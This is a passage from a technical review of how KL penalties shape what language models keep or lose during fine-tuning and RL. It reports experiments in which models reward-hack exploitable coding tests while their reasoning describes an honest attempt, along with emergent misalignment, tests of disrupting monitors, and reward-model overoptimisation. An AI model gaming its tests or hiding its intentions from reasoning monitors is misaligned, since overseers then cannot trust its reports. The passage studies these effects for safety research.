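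Their method, PACT, then protects these tokens during supervised fine-tuning on a new task. The reference model here is the safe model before fine-tuning, so the KL penalty preserves behaviour that developers want. In the main tests, a tenth of the training examples were harmful. Fine-tuning without a penalty raised harmful responses on the HarmBench benchmark from 7% to 95%. Wang and colleagues started from a KL penalty over the whole vocabulary and changed it step by step:

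| Version, each adding to the one above | Task accuracy | Harmful, StrongREJECT | Harmful, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL over the whole vocabulary | 89.3% | 36.7% | 73.0% |
| KL over 50 safety tokens only | 88.5% | 25.9% | 69.0% |
| Heavier weights on the most important tokens | 89.2% | 18.9% | 51.5% |
| Reference model also reads the response without the prompt | 88.7% | 6.7% | 10.5% |
| Less of that correction at later positions | 89.1% | 5.8% | 13.5% |

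Choosing the tokens alone was not enough, and the HarmBench result stayed at 69%. The largest improvement came from correcting the reference model's predictions. During training on a harmful example, the frozen reference model predicts each next token from a context that includes the harmful answer so far, which makes it less likely to refuse. If the model is safe mainly in the openings of its responses, its predictions are a poor training target later in the response. Mixing in the predictions it makes without the harmful prompt made the target safer, with little loss of accuracy.

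Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, use a KL penalty to add refusals instead of preserving them. Their target is a copy of the model with a "refusal direction" added to its internal activations, which makes it refuse everything. The model writes responses to 100 harmful prompts, and training reduces the reverse-KL terms between it and this copy for 50 safety tokens only. The averages below cover seven safety benchmarks and five capability benchmarks:

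| Model | Harmful responses, before | After | Persistence | Capability score, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.87% | 0.91% | 32% | 71.7 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.59% | 1.48% | 32% | 68.9 | 69.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.26% | 4.06% | 77% | 63.6 | 62.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.75% | 3.54% | 94% | 63.6 | 63.2 |

The method removed about two-thirds of the remaining harmful behaviour from the Qwen models, but very little from Llama-3-8B. Restricting which tokens the KL covered protected capability. When Li and colleagues applied the KL to the whole vocabulary, the average score on maths and coding fell by a further 3.9 points on Llama-3.2-3B and 2.3 points on Llama-3-8B, though by less than a point on the Qwen models.

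Fu and colleagues apply the KL penalty at every token of the model's own responses, rather than choosing tokens in advance. For harmful prompts, the target is a copy of the model given safety instructions. The gradient is small where the model and its target already agree, so training concentrates on the tokens where they differ. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on safe responses left the model further from the target, including at the start of responses. Their method balanced safety and reasoning better than the alternatives they tested, most clearly on the smaller models.

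A fixed list of tokens can increase harmful responses if it is poorly chosen. Li and colleagues choose their tokens by comparing the two copies on refusals that the steered copy writes. When they used the ordinary Llama-3-8B's responses instead, paragraph breaks dominated the list. Training then taught the model to insert blank lines rather than refuse, and its rate of harmful responses on the JailbreakBench benchmark rose from 1% to 75%.

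## Experiments that vary the strength of the penalty

A direct test of whether the KL penalty preserves unwanted behaviour would take a model that shows the behaviour at a known rate, train several copies to lose it, changing only β, and measure how much of the behaviour each copy kept. Few such tests exist, and there may be none on full-sized language models. This is the main gap in the evidence. The closest experiments each lack part of this design. Researchers have more often varied β in the opposite situation, where the reference model lacks the unwanted behaviour and training introduces it.

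### Removing behaviour the model already has

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) planted wrong answers in a small transformer (about 100,000 parameters) and then trained it with RL at six values of β. The task was to multiply two digits between 2 and 9, which gives 64 prompts. Every response was a two-digit string, so there were only 100 possible responses, and they could calculate the model's probabilities and the KL penalty exactly instead of sampling. During supervised training, 3% of the target probability on each prompt went to a wrong answer chosen in advance. The RL reward was 1 for either the correct answer or the planted one.

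The two answers earn the same reward, so the odds rule predicts that their relative odds stay fixed at every β above zero. Li and colleagues tracked the planted answer's share of all rewarded responses, averaged over prompts. This share started at about 13%. In one version of the task, where each prompt had its own planted answer, training without a penalty cut the share to about 2.5% and raised accuracy from 44% to 98%. At β = 0.3, the share did not fall and accuracy reached only 82%.

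Without a penalty, the planted share fell even though the reward accepted the planted answers, because all the prompts share the same weights. If "37" is the planted answer on one prompt, it still earns nothing on the other 63, so training lowers its probability there. This also lowers its probability on the one prompt that accepts it, a useful side effect of training that the KL penalty cancelled. When Li and colleagues gave each prompt its own copy of the network, the result no longer depended on how many prompts accepted the same wrong answer.

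The penalised model gave planted answers more often than before training, because RL made rewarded answers more common and planted answers kept the same share of them. The odds rule, applied to the probabilities used in supervised training, predicts that the planted answer will rise from about 3.5% of responses to about 11% at β = 0.3. It also predicts an accuracy of 82%, which matches the measurement, so this small model probably did reach the optimum. Without a penalty, accuracy was 98%, so planted answers made up at most 2% of responses.

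The KL penalty should help in the opposite version of the task, where every prompt accepts the same wrong answer and no prompt lowers its probability. Under GRPO without a penalty, the planted share rose by 66 percentage points there. Li and colleagues conclude that the penalty helps only when the reference model's mix of accepted answers is better than the mix training would reach without it.

The results also depend on the learning rate. At the two highest rates tested with the Adam optimiser, training without a penalty increased even the planted answers that only one prompt accepted. The β sweep used a single, lower rate. The larger limitation is that the reward never counted against a planted answer on its own prompt, so the experiment tests only what happens to a flaw that the reward misses.

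In the swear-word experiment on DistilGPT2 by Zhao and colleagues, the reward did oppose the behaviour, but weak penalties barely changed the results. At a penalty strength of 10, the experiment mainly compared training methods. Their method made bad outputs less likely than a version of standard RL did, for a similar average return (reward minus penalty).

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, used a full-sized model but varied a pull towards the original weights instead of a KL penalty. The model, VibeThinker-3B, gave unsafe responses in 15.4% of samples on 200 harmful requests. They trained it with evolution strategies, which add random noise to the weights to make many slightly different models, score each one, and move the weights towards the changes that scored well. One run also had an anchor, which shrank the distance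 from the original weights by 0.5% at every step, with all other settings the same.

| Training | Unsafe responses | Persistence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4% | – |
| Evolution strategies, no anchor | 13.8% | 89% |
| Evolution strategies, with anchor | 9.9% | 64% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty, β = 0.04 | 15.2% | 99% |

The anchored run removed 3.8 percentage points more of the unwanted behaviour (95% interval 1.6 to 6.1), although one might expect less removal when an anchor pulls the model back towards its original behaviour. A likely explanation is noise in the updates, each of which combines a consistent push towards the reward with a random part. In a simple model that Latif and colleagues analyse, the variance from the random part grows with every step without an anchor but levels off with one. Holding the model near its starting point can therefore help to remove a flaw when noise is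 the main obstacle.

This result may not carry over to a KL penalty, which penalises distance between output probabilities rather than between weights. The team also did only one training run per method, and had already checked earlier runs on the same test prompts.

The GRPO run left almost all of the behaviour in place, but it used a single β, so it does not show that the penalty was responsible. Tied rewards are at least as plausible an explanation. During training, a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's request) instructed the model to refuse harmful requests, so many groups of eight responses may have consisted entirely of refusals with the same reward. Latif and colleagues proposed this explanation but did not report how many groups tied.

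### Keeping out behaviour that the reference model lacks

There is much better evidence on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may start suggesting self-harm when asked for everyday advice. The reference model is the well-behaved model from before fine-tuning, so the question is how much new misbehaviour the penalty prevents, rather than whether existing misbehaviour persists.

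Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,400 examples from one of four sets. One contained code with hidden security flaws, and the others contained subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice. The training was supervised, with a KL penalty calculated on the same examples. An AI judge then rated the model's answers to general questions and to unseen questions from the training domain. The averages over the four sets were:

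| β | Misaligned answers, general questions | Misaligned answers, training domain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| 0.01 | 14.9% | 36.2% |
| 0.03 | 10.7% | 34.4% |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 19.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.04% | 4.5% |
| 1 | 0.05% | 2.3% |

Before fine-tuning, the model gave misaligned answers to 0.08% of the general questions (broad misalignment) and 1.3% of those in the training domains (narrow misalignment). A penalty of β = 0.1 thus prevented about nine-tenths of the broad misalignment that fine-tuning caused and almost half of the narrow misalignment. At β = 0.03, the broad effect was already 43% smaller while the narrow one had hardly changed, so the penalty can, to some extent, reduce broad misalignment without reducing narrow misalignment. Each figure comes from a single run per dataset. The larger Qwen2.5-32B showed a similar pattern at β = 0.1, where broad misalignment fell from 30.3%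 to 2.8% and narrow misalignment from 44.4% to 18.7%.

*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason why training on narrow examples causes broad misalignment. As Kaczér and colleagues summarise it, general misalignment is a more stable solution than misalignment confined to one domain and requires a smaller change to the weights. A KL penalty prevents the general solution only while it is applied. What the model has learned under the penalty still leans towards that solution, and a little further training without the penalty lets the misalignment spread.

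Unlike a KL penalty, training data can specify which behaviour to protect. Kaczér and colleagues mixed 5% extra examples of good answers into the training data, choosing answers to which deliberately misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the aligned model did. Broad misalignment fell to 1.0%, and the narrow behaviour stayed at 36.3%. However, 13% of answers to general questions were incoherent, compared with about 1% under the KL penalty.

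#### The same pull in the other direction

At β = 1, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers in the training domain only one percentage point more often than the original model (last column of the table), even though the training examples were consistently misaligned. The penalty helps in these runs because the reference model is well behaved. The penalty works the same way whatever the reference model's behaviour, so if the original model were misaligned and the examples were good, it should preserve the misalignment.

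An arithmetic test in the same paper comes close to showing this with a harmless habit. Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned the model on sums in which the operators had changed meaning, so that a plus sign meant multiplication and a multiplication sign meant addition. They also tried two more elaborate rearrangements. The penalty strength was 0.1:

| Meaning of the operators | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned, no penalty | Fine-tuned, KL penalty |
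|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 40.8% | 37.0% | 48.2% |
| Plus and times swapped | 0% | 30.0% | 0% |
| Second rearrangement | 1.0% | 34.3% | 1.0% |
| Third rearrangement | 0% | 37.7% | 0% |

The penalty slightly improved accuracy with the usual meanings, but with new meanings it stopped the model from learning anything measurable. Judging by these scores, the old behaviour persisted completely, even though every training example contradicted it.

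The effect is larger than the loss alone would suggest. Suppose the original model gives the right token under the new rules a probability ε of one in 10,000, and the training data always contain that token. Supervised training with a reverse-KL penalty minimises

−ln p + β · [ p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε)) ]

where p is the fine-tuned model's probability for the token. Setting the derivative to zero gives

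1/p = β · [ ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(ε/(1 − ε)) ]

At β = 1, the optimum is p = 14%, so the old behaviour largely survives. At β = 0.1, the optimum is p = 89%, so the model should learn a good part of the task. Training may have stopped well short of the optimum, or the code may have given the KL term more weight relative to the other term than the formula implies. Either way, the optimum for a given β again seems to be a poor guide to what behaviour remains after a real run.

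The penalty does not hinder learning on every unfamiliar task. Kaczér and colleagues also trained the model to answer questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. Its score rose from 0% to 41.6% without the penalty and to 44.6% with it. Faroese may be easier to learn because it requires new knowledge without contradicting a firm habit. A dominant flaw would be more like the habit of reading a plus sign as addition.

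### What the penalty costs and saves in capability

The arithmetic test used supervised examples, but Kaczér and colleagues also ran a small sweep with GRPO, training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on grade-school maths. Accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without a penalty, to 88% at β = 0.1 and to 78% at β = 0.3, but fell to 61% at β = 1.

At β = 1, the average reward on the test problems also fell, from 6.5 to 6.0. A policy at the optimum cannot earn less reward than the reference model on the training prompts, because copying the reference model would then give more reward and no penalty. Unless the reward fell only on the test problems, the run must have ended away from its optimum. A strong penalty can therefore interfere with training as well as change its objective.

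Developers accept these drawbacks because they hope to limit forgetting. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) is the source of the correlation between forgetting and KL divergence that Lambert reports. It also found that RL preserved old abilities better than supervised fine-tuning when the two performed similarly on the new task.

That advantage need not come from a KL penalty, since RL tends to keep a model near its starting point even without one. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), Chen, Razin and colleagues tried to separate the possible causes, and attributed the reduced forgetting to training on the model's own samples rather than to KL regularisation or the way RL scores responses. If that holds generally, a developer who lowers β to remove a flaw may lose less capability than the correlation suggests.

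### Limits against reward hacking

The oldest argument for a strong penalty is that it prevents reward hacking, but experiments that vary the penalty's strength give this only limited support. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) trained policies against one reward model and scored them with another, the "gold" model, a stand-in for human judgement. At a given KL divergence, policies trained with a KL penalty did not get measurably higher gold scores than policies trained without one. In their setting, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training earlier.

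*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found the same with newer models. It trained Llama-3.1-8B against a judge based on Qwen3-14B, with the penalty coefficient β set to 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and used a much larger model as the gold judge. Every policy showed similar reward hacking under the gold judge, regardless of β.

A stronger penalty can suppress hacking, but often by suppressing learning in general. On coding tasks with an exploitable grader, Zhao and colleagues compared their persona-preserving penalty with a heavier ordinary KL penalty. The heavier ordinary penalty reduced reward hacking, but the model's accuracy stayed within three points of the untrained model's under every system prompt, so it gained little from RL.

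*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains this by noting that β controls how far the policy moves but not in which direction. In its sweep on a summarisation task with Pythia 1B, raising β kept the policy closer to the reference model but reduced exploration. A method that blocked only the updates for which the reward model was unreliable reached a higher peak gold score at a moderate KL divergence. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that lowering β in steps during training worked better than keeping it constant, but not better than resetting the reference model.

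*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows theoretically that no penalty strength is enough when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Suppose one in a million of the reference model's responses has a reward that is at least 1,000 units too high. A policy that gives such responses 1% of the time, and otherwise copies the reference model, has a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats and gains at least 10 units of average reward. Now suppose one response in ten billion has a reward that is at least 100,000 units too high. A policy that gives those responses 0.1% of the time has a KL divergence of only 0.015 nats and gains at least 100 units.

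If the pattern continues, the gain in reward grows without limit while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. The policy earns a very large reward, but its responses are no better than the reference model's. With light-tailed errors, the policy can't gain this much reward while staying so close to the reference model. For instance, if the chance of an error above t were e^(−t), a policy that gave responses with errors above 1,000 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

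Kwa and colleagues found that existing reward models were consistent with light tails, so the theorem describes a risk with future rewards more than it explains the sweeps above. It also cannot apply to a reward that is always 0 or 1, because the error is then never larger than 1. Training on such a reward can still make a hack more likely, as the odds rule shows, but only by increasing the policy's KL divergence from the reference model.

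### Why a small KL divergence does not certify unchanged behaviour

Developers often log the KL divergence during training and may take a low value as a sign that the model has hardly changed. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality does provide a guarantee of this kind. For any behaviour,

|rate after training − rate in the reference model| ≤ √(KL / 2)

The guarantee is weak unless the KL divergence is tiny. Ruling out a change of more than one percentage point requires a KL divergence of at most 0.0002 nats for the whole response. In the flattery example, a KL divergence of 0.094 nats allows a change of up to 22 percentage points, and the actual change was 15.

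A small logged KL divergence can still allow a large change in behaviour. In the GRPO run by Latif and colleagues, the estimated divergence stayed below about 0.0019 nats per token. Over responses of around 770 tokens, that allows a total of up to 1.5 nats, which is enough to change how often a behaviour occurs by up to 85 percentage points. The estimate was also inexact, because the sampling settings meant that responses were not drawn from exactly the probabilities used to calculate it.

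Even a tight bound would cover only the prompts and context in which the code measured the KL divergence. Latif and colleagues point out that their penalty applied to responses written under the safety system prompt, whereas they tested the model in plain chat. For a small change u in the weights, the KL divergence on the training prompts is approximately

KL ≈ ½ · uᵀ F u

where the matrix F (the Fisher information) describes how sensitive the responses to those prompts are to each possible change. If a change in the weights affects only responses to other prompts, F gives it no weight and the penalty does not register it, however much it alters the model's behaviour elsewhere.

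The maths scores from that run illustrate the risk. The training prompts were harmful requests and general instructions, and the model's accuracy on 200 maths problems fell from 93% to 88%. That drop could be due to chance (p = 0.052). But the trained model also left 49 problems without a final answer, compared with 23 to 26 for the original model and the two trained with evolution strategies, even though its KL divergence on the training prompts was low.

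A KL penalty applied only on the training prompts can also limit changes in behaviour on other prompts. In the emergent misalignment experiments, Kaczér and colleagues calculated the KL only on the narrow examples, yet misalignment on general questions almost disappeared. Whether the penalty has this wider effect depends on how the model's responses to different prompts are connected inside the network, which the KL value does not measure. To find out whether an old flaw has gone or a new one has appeared, developers have to test for it in the setting where people will use the model.

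## Experiments in which the penalty changed the reasoning but not the behaviour

In two studies from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, reasoning models trained with a KL penalty learned to cheat on coding tests, but their written reasoning often still described an honest attempt. Without the penalty, the reasoning was more likely to mention the cheating.

### Coding problems with exploitable tests

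In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to reproduce an Anthropic experiment in which models that learned reward hacking also became misaligned in unrelated situations (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*). They trained four open models on programming-contest problems: Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion. The tests that graded the programs had three known flaws, each of which let a program pass without solving the problem. In the main setting, the system prompt described the flaws and told the model not to use them.

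A response earned 4 points for passing the tests and 1 point for putting its reasoning in the right format. The content of the reasoning earned nothing. The team removed easy problems, so the models could rarely earn the 4 points honestly. The team trained the models with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and included a KL penalty in the loss with a weight β of 0, 0.005 or 0.02.

All four models learned to hack the tests at most values of β. In a wider sweep on the larger Olmo model, which went up to β = 0.1, hacking appeared sooner when β was lower. Such weak penalties would not be expected to prevent hacking, because with a reward gap of 4 and β = 0.02, the odds rule multiplies the reference model's odds of hacking by exp(200).

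### Reasoning that describes an honest attempt

The first sign of a mismatch between reasoning and behaviour came from two runs on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, one without a penalty and one with β = 0.02. Both runs ended with similar rates of hacking, but with the penalty the model much more often wrote about solving the problem properly and then hacked the tests. It did this even though its system prompt included an emphatic instruction to match its reasoning to its output. Golechha and colleagues had run too few experiments, so they did not claim that the penalty caused the difference.

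In June 2026, UK AISI published a follow-up by the same three researchers. They used a language model as a monitor to compare each response's reasoning with its output. The monitor recorded a mismatch if the response hacked the tests without discussing it, or discussed hacking but did not do it. On the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, the penalty increased mismatches with all three random seeds. On Qwen-2.5-32B, with one seed, the mismatch rate rose from about 70% without the penalty to almost 100% with it.

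The 70% figure shows that reasoning can hide a hack without any KL penalty. UK AISI suspects that Qwen's earlier training included correct reasoning on such problems. Another possible exception comes from the March study, where the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model hacked without mentioning the hacks when it had also trained on synthetic documents about them. β was apparently zero in that case. The result came from a keyword search, which could have missed indirect descriptions.

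An outside study also suggests that the choice of model matters. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5 without a KL penalty on a more varied set of exploitable coding tasks. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating. Kimi also learned to hack, but they never saw it write that it was going to cheat. The study shows that leaving out the penalty does not guarantee that a model will reason openly about cheating, but it has no runs with a penalty, so it does not test UK AISI's finding.

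Hard problems may also have raised the number of mismatches. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tested whether a monitor could tell from a model's reasoning that a planted hint had influenced its answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.39 after training on easy maths problems and 0.21 after training on hard ones. Difficulty cannot explain the difference between UK AISI's runs with and without the penalty, because both used the same problems. But the penalty might have a smaller effect on problems that the model can often solve honestly.

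### Why the reasoning returns to old habits

According to UK AISI, this happens because the reward depends on the answer. If a model has to reason about a hack to find it, responses with that reasoning get more reward, and training reinforces the reasoning along with the hack. Once the model can hack reliably without discussing the hack, responses get the same reward whether or not they discuss it. The KL penalty still favours the reasoning the reference model would write, which is an honest attempt at the problem.

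At β = 0.02, the KL term made up only about 2–3% of the total loss. In UK AISI's runs, the reward did not oppose the term's pull towards the reference model once the hack no longer depended on the reasoning, which would explain how such a small penalty could have a large effect. In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, the pull apparently reversed progress even on tokens that the model needed to get right to earn its reward.

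UK AISI calls this its current hypothesis. It also considered whether the models had simply memorised the three hacks, which work on almost every problem, but thought this unlikely because Olmo hacked openly when trained without the penalty. That comparison shows that memorisation alone does not hide the hack, but memorisation could still be necessary, because a model that has memorised a hack can use it without reasoning about it. More varied hacks might therefore produce fewer mismatches between reasoning and behaviour, but these experiments did not test that.

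The researchers also measured the KL divergence separately for the reasoning and the answer. The divergence on reasoning tokens was much lower in a run with hidden hacking than in a run that rewarded matching reasoning. This fits the hypothesis but adds little support, because reasoning that describes an honest attempt will resemble the reference model's anyway.

UK AISI sets out the outcomes it expects under different conditions:

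| Can the model exploit the tests? | Can it find the hack without written reasoning? | KL penalty? | Expected outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Either | No hacking, and reasoning that reflects a real attempt |
| Yes | No | Either | Hacking, with reasoning that describes it |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Hacking, with reasoning that looks like the reference model's |
| Yes | Yes | No | Hacking, usually with reasoning that describes it, though this can drift |

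The second row applies only if the reward outweighs the penalty. A strong enough penalty could stop the model from learning the hack. The last row does not fit Qwen, which hid most of its hacking even without a penalty.

It is hard to say how often the conditions in the third row occur in commercial training. UK AISI found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini could almost always find known exploits in several test environments without reasoning first, but this doesn't show that they would choose to. The researchers do not know how many leading developers use a KL penalty, and developers may have removed flaws as easy to exploit as the three in these experiments.

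### The two parts of the penalty

The odds rule allows a more exact prediction. The KL divergence for a whole response is the sum of one term for the reasoning and another for the answer given that reasoning. Planning a hack openly raises the first term but lowers the second, because the reference model is more likely to produce the hack after a plan for it. Hiding the plan has the opposite effect.

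Suppose the reference model plans a hack in one response out of 10,000 and then carries it out half the time. In all other responses it reasons honestly, but it still hacks the tests once in 1,000 times. A policy that always hacks in one of these two ways has the following KL divergence from the reference model, in nats:

| Kind of hack | From the reasoning | From the answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
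| Planned openly | 9.2 | 0.7 | 9.9 |
| Hidden behind honest reasoning | almost 0 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

Both kinds of hack earn the same reward, so at any β above zero the best policy produces them in the same proportions as the reference model. Here the hidden kind is 20 times as common as the other, so about 95% of hacks are hidden.

If the reference model hacks after honest reasoning only once in a million times, a hidden hack adds 13.8 nats to the KL divergence, and the best policy plans 98% of its hacks openly. An exact KL penalty can therefore favour open reasoning if hacking after honest reasoning is rare enough in the reference model.

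The usual token-by-token penalty in GRPO's loss leaves out each token's effect on later tokens, so it does not make this trade-off. Once the model hacks reliably after either kind of reasoning, this penalty pushes it toward honest-looking reasoning in both examples. The form of the penalty may therefore have contributed to the mismatch.

The UK AISI team put what they called a reverse KL penalty in the loss, but did not name the estimator in either post. They built their training code on TRL, and Shah and colleagues report that incorrect gradient estimators have spread to public libraries, including TRL. A useful test would be to repeat the runs with k1 in the reward and count the divergence in the answer when updating the reasoning tokens. If the mismatch between reasoning and behaviour became much less common, the token-by-token loss would be a likely cause.

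### Freeing the reasoning, or rewarding it for matching

UK AISI applied the KL penalty only to the answer. This roughly halved the mismatch rate, to about 50%, but the model continued to hack. One sentence in the post places the penalty on the reasoning instead, but the heading, figure caption and summary all place it on the answer.

The reduction supports the idea that pressure on the reasoning tokens matters, but the remaining mismatches are harder to explain. In the example above, a penalty on the answer alone is 0.7 nats for an open hack and 6.9 for a hidden one, so the best policy would always plan openly. Under a token-by-token loss, the reasoning tokens would have no direct penalty, as in the runs with β at zero. The mismatches may remain because the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so a penalty on one can also affect the other.

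The second variation kept the KL penalty on all tokens but deducted 0.5 points when the monitor found a mismatch between the reasoning and the output. A successful hack still earned 4 points. With this deduction, the reasoning matched the output almost every time.

The odds rule predicts a large effect from even this small deduction. At β = 0.02, a gap of 0.5 points multiplies the odds of a hidden hack by exp(−25), which easily outweighs the reference model's 20:1 preference in the example. Training doesn't follow the rule exactly, but the result is in the expected direction.

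The improvement is difficult to interpret because the same monitor supplied the training signal and measured the result. The model may have learned to describe its intentions accurately, or it may have learned to write what this monitor accepts. In either case, the deduction makes hacking more visible but does not discourage it. UK AISI is also unsure whether training on the content of the reasoning has harmful side effects.

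### Open hacking and wider misalignment

UK AISI also ran other tests on the models, including opportunities to disrupt a monitoring system or frame a colleague. Models whose reasoning openly matched their hacking had a misalignment rate about three times that of models whose reasoning hid it.

The presence of a KL penalty is not enough to explain the difference, because the misalignment rate was also high in the run that combined the penalty with the deduction for mismatches. The penalty could still have contributed by keeping the model's general behaviour close to the reference model's, as it did in the emergent misalignment experiments by Kaczér and colleagues. In that case, the deduction may have let the model move further from the reference.

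UK AISI tentatively suggests that a model that reasons openly about breaking the rules may learn a more general lesson about how to behave, while one that hides the hack may learn something closer to a memorised trick, which affects little else. If this is right, the models that are easier to monitor would also become more misaligned from the same hacks.

Other results make this less certain. In the March study, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model had an average misalignment score of 4.0% without a penalty and 4.3% with a penalty of β = 0.02, even though the penalty made its reasoning much less accurate. Yudelson and Ivanov found essentially no wider misalignment in GPT-OSS-120b, which wrote openly about cheating, so open reasoning about hacks is evidently not enough to cause it.

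The tests may also understate misalignment in models that hide their intentions. Golechha and colleagues warn that misalignment may be harder to detect in a model that does not reason openly about its goals. A low score could mean that the model behaves better, or only that the tests missed its bad behaviour.

### Resemblance to the reference model is weak evidence of good behaviour

One part of a response can persist through training while another changes. In the penalised runs, the model's reasoning still described an honest attempt, as the reference model's did, but the honest behaviour largely disappeared. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that training had preserved the good behaviour.

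The same mechanism could mislead a developer who is trying to remove an unwanted behaviour. Suppose the reference model plans how to please the user and then flatters them, and the reward depends only on the final answer. If the model being trained can learn to answer frankly regardless of its reasoning, a KL penalty could preserve the plan to please even though the answer becomes frank. A developer who checked only the reasoning would then overestimate how much flattery remained. UK AISI did not test this case, but it follows from the same explanation. Measuring persistence separately in the reasoning and the answer would reveal it.

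Other work shows similar gaps between how the reasoning looks and how it affects the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) includes a coding task designed to expose models that describe real debugging but submit programs that merely pass the visible tests. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that written reasoning became shorter early in training on tasks without automatically checkable answers, and that a stronger KL penalty helped preserve its length. Longer reasoning may look more like the reference model's, but its length does not show whether the answer depends on it.

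UK AISI argues that a KL penalty on reasoning tokens counts as training the chain of thought, even if no reward depends on it. Companies that say they do not train on the chain of thought should therefore disclose such penalties. The penalty can make a model's reasoning look normal without making its answer safe, so people who read the reasoning to catch bad behaviour could miss it.

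## Experiments that change which model serves as reference

In most of the experiments so far, the reference model is a frozen copy of the model that training starts from, but *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) notes that it can be a different model. Any model that can assign probabilities to the policy's responses can serve as the reference.

The starting model determines which responses the policy samples early in training, but the reference model determines where training would end if it reached the optimum, because the formula for the best policy contains π_ref and not the starting weights. Suppose the starting model flatters 20% of the time and flattery does not affect the reward. If the reference model is a copy of the starting model, the odds rule leaves flattery at 20%. If the reference model flatters only 1% of the time, flattery falls to 1% because of the KL penalty. If flattery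 instead raises the reward by 0.1 units and β = 0.1, the policy ends up flattering 40% of the time with the copy as reference and 2.7% with the cleaner model.

When the starting model differs from the reference model, persistence should be measured relative to the starting model's rate of unwanted behaviour. For example, if that rate falls from 20% to 1% after training, persistence is 5%.

*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) points out that a KL divergence measured from a fixed reference model restricts the direction of updates. A developer can change that direction only by changing the reference, not by adjusting β.

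### Candidates for the reference model

Each candidate would release the policy from some flaws, but might also lack something worth keeping:

| Reference model | Flaws it would stop preserving | What it might lack |
|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint, when training starts from a later model | Those that earlier RL introduced, such as reward hacks | Skills that earlier RL taught |
| Checkpoint from before a flaw appeared | That flaw | Everything else the model learned since |
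| Safety-trained model | Compliance with harmful requests | Willingness to answer harmless ones, specialist skills |
| Average of several models | Flaws that only some of them have | Rare skills that only some of them have |
| Same model with a corrective prompt | Flaws that the prompt suppresses | Little ability, but the prompt may make it overcautious |

*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) trains in rounds and always uses the initial model as the reference, rather than the previous round's model, so a flaw that appears in one round does not become part of the reference for the next. The penalty applies only to tokens whose probability the reward neither raises nor lowers. It therefore does not counteract the reward on other tokens, but it still protects any flaw in the initial model that the reward does not affect.

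A safety-trained reference can pass on its own flaws. In Chen and colleagues' GRPO experiments on harmful requests, one model ended up refusing a quarter of harmless prompts. If that model became the reference for further training, the KL penalty would preserve those refusals unless the reward penalized them.

A prompted reference is a frozen copy of the model whose input includes an extra instruction that the policy's input lacks. Fu and colleagues used one for safety training, with no separate reward. In the PACT experiments by Wang and colleagues, the largest improvement came from omitting the harmful prompt from the reference's input for part of its predictions, which is good evidence that a reference's context can matter as much as its weights. But the starting model was already safe, so the experiment measured how well the reference prevented new harm.

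### A reference that has lost good behaviour

A reference model can be free of a flaw because it has a narrower range of behaviour. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, study what happens when that range excludes something the developer wants. Distillation trains a small model on a larger model's output, and it tends to keep common kinds of output and lose rare ones. Developers often distil first, then align the small model to human preferences with a copy of itself as the reference. Cha and Cho compare this with aligning the larger model before distilling it.

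The main test uses points on a plane instead of text. The true distribution is a mixture of eight equal Gaussian clusters. The broad reference is a six-cluster model fitted to samples from that distribution, and the narrow reference is a distilled model with three or four clusters. The reward is 10 at the centre of one chosen cluster and falls with distance from it.

The narrow model's samples look as plausible as the broad model's, with an average log-probability under the true distribution of −2.270, compared with −2.272. The difference appears only in coverage, the average log-probability that each model gives to samples from the true distribution, which is −2.96 for a four-cluster model and −2.01 for the broad one. A developer who judged a candidate reference by the quality of its samples would therefore miss the loss of coverage.

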